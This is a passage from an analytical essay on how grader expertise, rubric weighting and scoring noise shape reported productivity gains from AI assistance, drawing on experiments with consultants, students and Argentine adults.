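In the first row, the lay grader's gain is 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.29. The expert's is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06, so the expert finds AI made the texts slightly worse. In the second row, AI adds facts and analysis but leaves the writing unchanged, and the lay grader finds less than half the gain the expert finds.

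Each grader's weights add up to 1, so the difference between the two gains has a simple form:

lay gain − expert gain = 0.5 × (change in presentation − change in substance)

The 0.5 is the difference between the two graders' weights on substance. Compared with an expert, a lay grader overstates the gain when presentation improves more than substance and understates it when substance improves more. If both improve equally, the two graders report the same gain. Readers therefore can't tell whether an experiment's result is too high or too low just from knowing that it used lay graders.

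A lay grader's weights can easily hide a loss in substance. With the weights above, a rise of only about 0.09 in presentation offsets a 0.2 fall in substance. With the expert's weights, presentation would have to rise by 0.8.

The rubric's criteria affect the weights as much as the grader's knowledge does, so the same lay grader could rank the two renewal memos in opposite orders under different rubrics.

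The model is a simplification. A grade may not be the sum of substance and presentation, since a wrong deadline can make a memo worthless however well it reads. Graders may also add or deduct points just because they suspect that a machine wrote the text.

### Noise and the choice of unit

Noise doesn't change the expected gain in points, but it shrinks a gain stated in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread:

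gain in standard deviations = gain in points / √(variance of quality + variance of noise)

Suppose AI adds 1 point to the average score, and the texts' real quality has a standard deviation of 2 points. Perfectly consistent graders would report a gain of 0.5 standard deviations. If grading noise also has a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores have a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8, and the reported gain falls to 0.35. Averaging three independent graders per text would raise it to 0.43.

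In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Professionals with more than five years' experience in the field graded each piece of work out of 7. The average grade rose from 3.32 without AI to 3.91 with it, a gain of 18%, or 0.34 standard deviations.

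These figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If we assume that half of the variance is noise, removing it would raise the gain to about 0.48 standard deviations, even though the writing would be the same.

This makes it hard to compare experiments. According to Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, an early experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) with 444 college-educated professionals found that ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by about 0.45 standard deviations. That is more than Merali's 0.34, but the tasks and workers were different, and less noisy grading could produce such a difference by itself. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the ChatGPT of that time helped more than later models.

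An even larger discrepancy appears in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The experiment used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, so its results are dated. On a set of product-development tasks, consultants without AI averaged 4.38 out of 10, and those with GPT-4 scored 1.31 points higher. This 30% gain is less than twice Merali's 18%. But the standard deviation among consultants without AI was only 0.45 points, so the gain was about 2.9 standard deviations, more than eight times Merali's.

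Most of that difference probably comes from averaging. A consultant's score combined grades from three graders on each of up to 18 answers, which cancels much of the noise and evens out the person's better and worse answers. Merali's standard deviation is for grades on single tasks.

Percentage gains depend on how generous the grader is. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same answers, it gave the consultants without AI an average of 7.10, higher than the human graders did. The gain from using AI was similar in points, 1.22 under GPT-4's grading and 1.31 under the human graders', but GPT-4's higher starting score made its gain only 17%. Someone who compared only the percentages would think the human graders had seen almost twice the improvement.

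### When AI makes a wrong answer more persuasive

In the other half of the consultant experiment, substance and presentation moved in opposite directions. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 373 consultants a business case designed to be too hard for GPT-4 without careful human guidance. The consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. Only one recommendation was correct.

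The researchers measured correctness separately from coherence, which covered how clear, persuasive and well supported the argument was.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average coherence, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The consultants who used GPT-4 gave the wrong advice more often but argued for it better. When they also received an introduction to prompting, with videos and written guidance, their answers were even more coherent and even less often correct.

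BCG consultants who had not taken part in the experiment and business students with grading experience both graded every response for coherence, and the researchers averaged the two grades. Nobody told the graders which recommendation was correct, and the rubric was about the argument. With this rubric, *a* in the formula was close to zero even for professionals who could have worked out the right answer.

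Among consultants who gave wrong recommendations, those without AI averaged 5.3 for coherence. Those with AI scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher, or roughly 7, after adjustment for their background and earlier performance. Correct recommendations written without AI averaged 6.0. A chief executive who judged these recommendations by their arguments would often have preferred a wrong one written with GPT-4 to a right one written without it. The comparison is rough, because only 105 people gave wrong recommendations and AI affected who gave them.

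How much weight would correctness need for the overall effect of GPT-4 to be negative? Suppose a correct recommendation is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing. GPT-4 without the introduction then cost 1.39 points of correctness and added 1.05 points of coherence. The two cancel out if correctness has a weight of

1.05 / (1.39 + 1.05) = 0.43

A grader would conclude that GPT-4 had made the recommendations worse if correctness counted for more than 43% of the grade, and better if it counted for less. When GPT-4 came with the introduction to prompting, the threshold is 38%. Both figures depend on scoring a correct answer as 10 points, but any scale would have some threshold.

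The researchers designed this case to make a 2023 model fail, so it can't be used to estimate how often substance and presentation diverge in ordinary work. It does show that they can diverge widely without the difference appearing in experienced professionals' grades.

### When content and writing improve together

Cruces and colleagues found almost no divergence. In late 2025 they had 1,174 adults in Argentina reply to an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. Participants had to diagnose the problem from a report with text, a figure and a table, then propose a solution. About half had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

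Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, graded every reply ten times using a detailed rubric for each version of the task, and the researchers averaged the results. Content counted for two thirds of the score and writing for one third, so *a* and *b* were explicit. The content score allowed up to 6 points for the diagnosis and 4 for the solution, but a solution that didn't address the root cause earned nothing. The writing score allowed up to 4 points for organisation, 3 for clarity, 2 for spelling and grammar, and 1 for tone.

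The table shows the gains from access to the assistant, in standard deviations. People in the less educated group had either never started a degree or similar course after secondary school or had completed less than half of one.

| | Less educated | More educated |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| Writing | 1.20 | 0.82 |
| Overall | 1.24 | 0.83 |

Writing improved only slightly more than content in both groups, so changing the weights would make little difference. Applying the invented weights to the less educated group's two gains gives 1.19 for the lay grader and 1.17 for the expert. The published overall gain is a little higher than either component's gain because combining two scores reduces their spread, as averaging several graders' scores does.

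Part of the content score depended on a matter of fact, whether the reply identified the root cause. Access to the assistant raised the share of participants who did so from 50% to 84% in the less educated group and from 65% to 88% in the more educated group. The grader knew the root cause, so good organisation could not make a wrong diagnosis count as correct.

The task was unusually easy to grade. Cruces and colleagues designed it so that the report contained everything a participant needed, with no knowledge of the trade required. A lay grader with the rubric could therefore have checked most of the content. Legal advice that depends on recent case law would be much harder to grade this way, and a model would be more likely to get it wrong.

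A model grader may also favour a model's prose. To check the grades, two economics students marked a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI. The researchers told them not to mark replies down for seeming suspiciously good. Their marks correlated with the model's at more than 0.9, which is stronger evidence for the ranking of the replies than for the size of the gain. If the model gave every AI-assisted reply a small bonus, the correlation could stay high while the measured gain rose by the full bonus.

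### The text and its writer

Writing a better text with an assistant doesn't necessarily mean the writer knows more. After the email task, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked participants to explain the root cause to their boss and answer two questions about the report. Less educated participants who had used the assistant earlier scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on these questions than those who hadn't, compared with 1.24 higher on the email. Among more educated participants, the difference on the questions was 0.07, which was not statistically significant.

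Among participants who asked the assistant for a lot of help, those who spent little time on the task wrote emails that scored as well as the emails of those who spent longer. But the participants who spent little time scored 0.67 standard deviations lower on the later questions.

Whether it matters who wrote a text depends on what the employer needs. An employer who needs only a good email benefits from a better one, whoever wrote it. But if a client will phone the next day with questions about a memo, the writer's understanding is part of the service, and a grade on the memo doesn't measure that understanding.

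In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn that some gains on simple tasks may reflect "passive pasting", in which workers submit a model's output unchanged. This was common in the email experiment, where 64% of those who used the assistant copied its full text into their final reply. The more people paste, the more an experiment compares a model's writing with a person's, and the more its result depends on how graders react to the model's style.

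### Graders with degrees in other subjects

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, assessed both the essays students wrote with access to AI and their later writing without it. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Some students could use AI, including an account with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and others couldn't. About a week later, all of them wrote a second essay on the same topic without AI.

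The researchers recruited 309 graders online, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, and excluded 23 who failed a comprehension check. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that graders recruited this way may have limited expertise. A degree in history or accounting, for example, doesn't make someone an expert in gene editing. The graders could look up facts, and they had a better chance of a $10 bonus if their scores resembled those other graders gave the same essays. The bonus encourages consistency, but it may also encourage graders to rely on features that everyone can see.

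Three or four human graders scored each essay from 0 to 10 for overall quality and on five general criteria. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored it on the same criteria, and the researchers averaged the human and model scores. The table shows the gains in points for students whose first session allowed AI.

| Criterion | First essay, AI allowed | Second essay, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and structure | 0.45 | 0.24 |
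| Writing style and clarity | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy of content | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Use of evidence and examples | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Overall quality | 0.45 | 0.33 |

For the first essay, the gain in overall quality was 8% of the other students' average, or 0.34 standard deviations. Merali reports a gain of 18%, which was also 0.34 standard deviations.

In the first essays, scores improved most on the two presentation criteria, by an average of 0.42 points, compared with 0.25 for accuracy, evidence and relevance. With the invented weights, the gain would be 0.37 for a lay grader, about a third larger than the 0.28 for an expert. However, each of the five estimates is uncertain by about 0.2 points in either direction, so the ordering could be due to chance.

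Scoring criteria separately also doesn't guarantee that graders judge them independently. Most of the people who scored accuracy lacked training in the topic, and a well-organised essay may have looked more accurate to them. The formula requires the actual change in substance, which these scores can only approximate.

A multiple-choice test provided independent evidence that some of the improvement was real learning. Immediately afterwards, students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who got 56% of the questions right. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

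But the essay grades did not show which students had learned. The researchers grouped students by how they had used ChatGPT and compared each group with the students who had no AI.

| Use of ChatGPT | First essay | First test | Second essay | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To write for them (7 students) | +1.50 | +0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| To explain the topic (46 students) | +0.09 | +0.34 | +0.23 | +0.24 |

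These figures are in standard deviations. The first essays suggest that ChatGPT greatly helped the students who had it write for them and hardly helped those who asked it for explanations. The second essays and tests suggest the opposite. Seven students are far too few for a firm conclusion, and the students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The graders may still have been right about the first essays, since ChatGPT may well have written good ones.

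### One overall grade from experienced professionals

Merali's graders had years of experience in the fields they graded, so there is no reason to assume they graded like lay people. But they gave only one grade, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 0.60-point rise came from better analysis and how much from better writing. Results from the GDPval benchmark suggest that experts can also reward layout.

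The gain was 0.82 points on tasks that were mainly analysis and writing, such as interpreting test results, and 0.27 points on tasks that needed other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. The difference was not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if graders mostly rewarded fluent prose. A simpler explanation is that the participants had only a text-based chatbot, which couldn't help much with tasks like making the chart.

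Merali also found that models trained with more computing power did steadily better work alone, while the quality of people's work with those models stayed about the same. His explanation is that people stop improving their work once it seems good enough. Another possible explanation is that the graders couldn't recognise better work. If the same graders scored both kinds of work, this is less likely, because they scored the models' own work steadily higher.

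The grades also affected the economic result. Participants earned $15 for any work with a grade of at least 2, and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more. With AI, their total earnings per minute rose by 146%, from $0.73 to $1.79. About 53% of that increase came from working faster and 47% from higher grades, so almost half of it depends on the graders' judgement. Faster work alone raised base pay per minute by 81%. That gain would hold even if the higher grades reflected only polish, as long as a grade of 2 really meant the work was usable.

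Researchers can measure gains in speed without a grader, but the value of those gains depends on the quality of what people produce. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put productivity gains at about 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. They also find that over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. On such tasks, a model is more likely to get the substance right, and a grader is better able to check it. Grading could distort the reported gains more for complex professional work, where the substance is harder to get right and to check, but researchers have tested such work less often.

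### Insiders, outsiders and parts of a task

The choice of grader matters especially when researchers ask whether AI lets people do someone else's job. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, an experiment at a large UK firm. People from one occupation, a neighbouring one and a distant one attempted tasks central to the first, and a random selection of them had a custom-built AI tool. The tool narrowed the gap with people in the first occupation more for the neighbouring occupation than for the distant one. It also helped outsiders more with planning the work than with carrying it out. The researchers call the point at which AI no longer meaningfully narrows the gap a "GenAI wall".

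A grader can see such a wall only by recognising what the outsider's work lacks. Suppose that, with AI, an outsider's text matches an insider's in presentation but is 0.4 lower in substance. The hypothetical lay grader would score the outsider's text 0.12 lower overall, and the expert would score it 0.32 lower. With some noise in the scores, the lay grader might find no wall and conclude that the firm could assign the work to anyone. AI tends to make everyone's writing similarly fluent, so the wall that Vendraminelli and colleagues found suggests that their measures picked up more than fluency. Distant outsiders may also have been less skilled at instructing the tool.

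Grading a piece of work in small parts can show where AI text helps. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 34 finance professionals do a complex valuation with GPT-4o and analysed the results by subtask, giving 1,178 observations. Quality was higher in subtasks where the person had used more of GPT-4o's text. It was lower where the conversation was cluttered, for example because GPT-4o had brought in irrelevant information or switched to a different part of the task. Quality was about three times as strongly linked to clutter as to the subtask's difficulty.

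Less experienced professionals did better when they used more AI text and worse when the conversation was cluttered. Both links were weaker for more experienced professionals. A single grade for the whole valuation would have combined the two effects.

Everyone in the study had GPT-4o, so the study doesn't measure the gain from having it. The link between use of AI text and quality doesn't measure that gain either, because people who knew what to ask for may have used more of the text and also produced better valuations for other reasons.

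### Grading the same texts again

The most direct way to measure how much a gain depends on grading is to regrade the same texts with different graders or criteria. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did this for the 385 consultants who worked on product development. Each had up to 18 tasks related to launching a new shoe, from proposing ideas and segmenting the market to writing a press release.

The original graders were ten MBA students. They used simple rubrics that covered creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question. They knew about business but not necessarily about shoes, so they were closer to quasi-experts than to lay graders. The new graders were product or industrial design students with experience designing footwear. The gains below are for consultants who had access to GPT-4 but did not receive the introduction to prompting.

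| Grader | What they graded | Average without AI | Gain in points | Gain in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students | All 18 tasks | 4.38 | 1.31 | 30% |
| GPT-4 | All 18 tasks | 7.10 | 1.22 | 17% |
| Design students | All 18 tasks | 4.50 | 1.61 | 36% |
| Design students | Creativity of single shoe ideas | 4.04 | 0.47 | 12% |

On the full set of tasks, graders who knew more about footwear reported a larger gain. Dell'Acqua and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that AI-generated text doesn't systematically fool graders. It counts against the idea that the MBA students were impressed only because they knew nothing about shoes. But experience designing shoes is little help in judging a market analysis or a memo to employees, and both groups may have responded to the same polished writing. The researchers name possible bias in subjective grades as a key limitation.

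Adjusting for the number of spelling and grammar errors made almost no difference to the gain. This rules out spelling and grammar as the explanation, but not other aspects of presentation such as organisation, fluency or length.

The gain was much smaller when the design students graded single ideas. The researchers split each consultant's list into separate ideas, mixed them up, and told the graders to ignore spelling and grammar and judge only creativity. This result is what one would expect if presentation had contributed a good deal to the original gain, because an idea graded on its own gets no credit for belonging to a long, tidy list. But the regrading also covered only one of the 18 questions and a narrower kind of quality, so a fairer comparison would use the MBA students' grades for that same question.

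Cruces and colleagues varied the criteria more than the graders. They asked an independent researcher to regrade the emails with AI without seeing their detailed rubric. The researcher tried three methods: a rubric written by a model, the same rubric with a sheet of facts about each task, and pairwise comparisons combined into Elo ratings. Under all three, the assistant raised scores and narrowed the gap between the education groups. The Elo ratings correlated at 0.78 with the original scores. Replacing GPT-5 mini with Claude Haiku 4.5 made the gains somewhat larger, and replacing it with Gemini Flash 3.0 made them somewhat smaller.

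The gains appeared larger with more detailed criteria, so vague criteria do not always inflate the measured benefits of AI. The assistant had greatly improved the content of these emails, and the formula predicts that a grader who gives more weight to content will then find a larger gain. More detailed criteria may also have reduced noise, which would raise the gain measured in standard deviations even if the weights stayed the same.

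Neither regrading compared lay graders with domain experts on the same texts. How much lay grading distorts the results of experiments on professional writing is therefore still inferred from how the two groups differ in other studies.

Two panels of graders could provide more than a check. In the first example, the lay gain of 0.29 and the expert gain of −0.06 give two equations:

0.3 × (change in substance) + 0.7 × (change in presentation) = 0.29

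0.8 × (change in substance) + 0.2 × (change in presentation) = −0.06

The only solution is −0.2 for substance and +0.5 for presentation, which can't be worked out from either panel's scores alone. Researchers would first have to estimate each panel's weights, for instance by planting known errors in some of the texts, as Wu and Aji did.

The panels also have to be quite different from each other. Suppose one gives equal weight to substance and presentation, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. For the same texts, their gains would be 0.15 and 0.08, and

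change in substance = 5 × (second panel's gain) − 4 × (first panel's gain)

which is again −0.2. But if noise raised the second panel's gain from 0.08 to 0.13, the answer would become +0.05, and the researchers would report that AI had improved the substance when it had made it worse. Two groups of students with similar habits could easily be this close together. Practising lawyers and lay readers would probably be a better pair for the renewal memos.
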